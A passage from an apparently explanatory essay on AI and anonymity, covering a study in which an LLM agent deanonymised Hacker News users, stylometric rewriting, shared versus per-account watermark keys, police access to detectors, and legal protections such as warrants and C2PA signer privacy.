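*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify people from summaries of their online posts. The test used 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles. An AI summarised each user's posts without names, links or other direct identifiers, and an agent with web search then tried to work out who each person was. It identified 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no answer for most of the others. Each attempt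 cost between $1 and $4.

The agent relied more on facts such as careers and interests than on style. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn profile are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide. Even so, the low price matters, because a human investigator following the same clues would have needed hours per person, which protected most people who were not worth the effort.

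Piper suggests that writers who want to stay anonymous may have to change their style or let an AI rewrite their prose. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that works out which features of a news article point to its author, then uses them to guide a rewrite. Zhang and Zhang report that these rewrites made authors harder to identify while preserving the meaning.

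A whistleblower who has Claude rewrite a statement to hide her writing style also adds Claude's watermark to it. If all users share one watermark key, the mark reveals only that she used Claude, which is probably a good trade for hiding her style. If each account has its own key, the mark would point to her account, and the step she took to protect herself could expose her. Either way, she would also have given the provider a copy of the statement.

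### Protections against wider use

Europol could extend the printer tracing system from banknotes to other documents because every page already contained a serial number. Police can't similarly repurpose a watermark with a shared key to trace people, because it can show only that the provider's AI was probably involved, whatever the crime and however many texts they test.

A shared key also protects texts that people have already published. If a provider switched to a separate key for each customer in 2028, it could identify customers from later texts through their marks, but not from a letter written in 2026. One-time certificates protect old photographs in a similar way.

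Users still have to trust the provider's claim that the key is shared. Aremu and colleagues recommend that providers disclose how many users share a key, how long they use it, and who can access the detectors and the list of keys. Users would have to trust that disclosure too, unless an independent auditor could inspect the system.

The number of keys also determines what police can do with the detectors that the Code of Practice makes available to them. If all customers share a key, the detector doesn't show which customer generated a text. If each customer has a separate key, an officer with the list of accounts could test any anonymous text, including texts unrelated to the original investigation. Changing the keys regularly would protect old texts only if the provider also destroyed the old lists. Aremu and colleagues did not test any of these measures.

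A warrant requirement for users' conversations is a legal limit, so it does not depend on a company's goodwill. Stanford CIS interprets the US government's warrant to OpenAI as a concession that the Stored Communications Act, which protects electronic communications, applies to AI companies. Under that interpretation, users would have more protection than printer owners had when the Secret Service asked for customer records, apparently without a subpoena. But a warrant requirement does not restrict police to particular kinds of crime, and it offers little protection in a country where criticising the government is illegal.

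A provider's policy on which requests it accepts and Google's no-logging policy for photograph certificates are weaker still, because the companies can change them. Deleting records is more dependable, as long as the company does so before a court orders it to keep them.

For signed records, the company or news agency can avoid holding information that identifies the signer. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, gives the example of a photographer who documents human rights abuses for a news agency. The agency wants to confirm that one of its photographers took the picture without being able to tell which one, because a government could then force it to name her.
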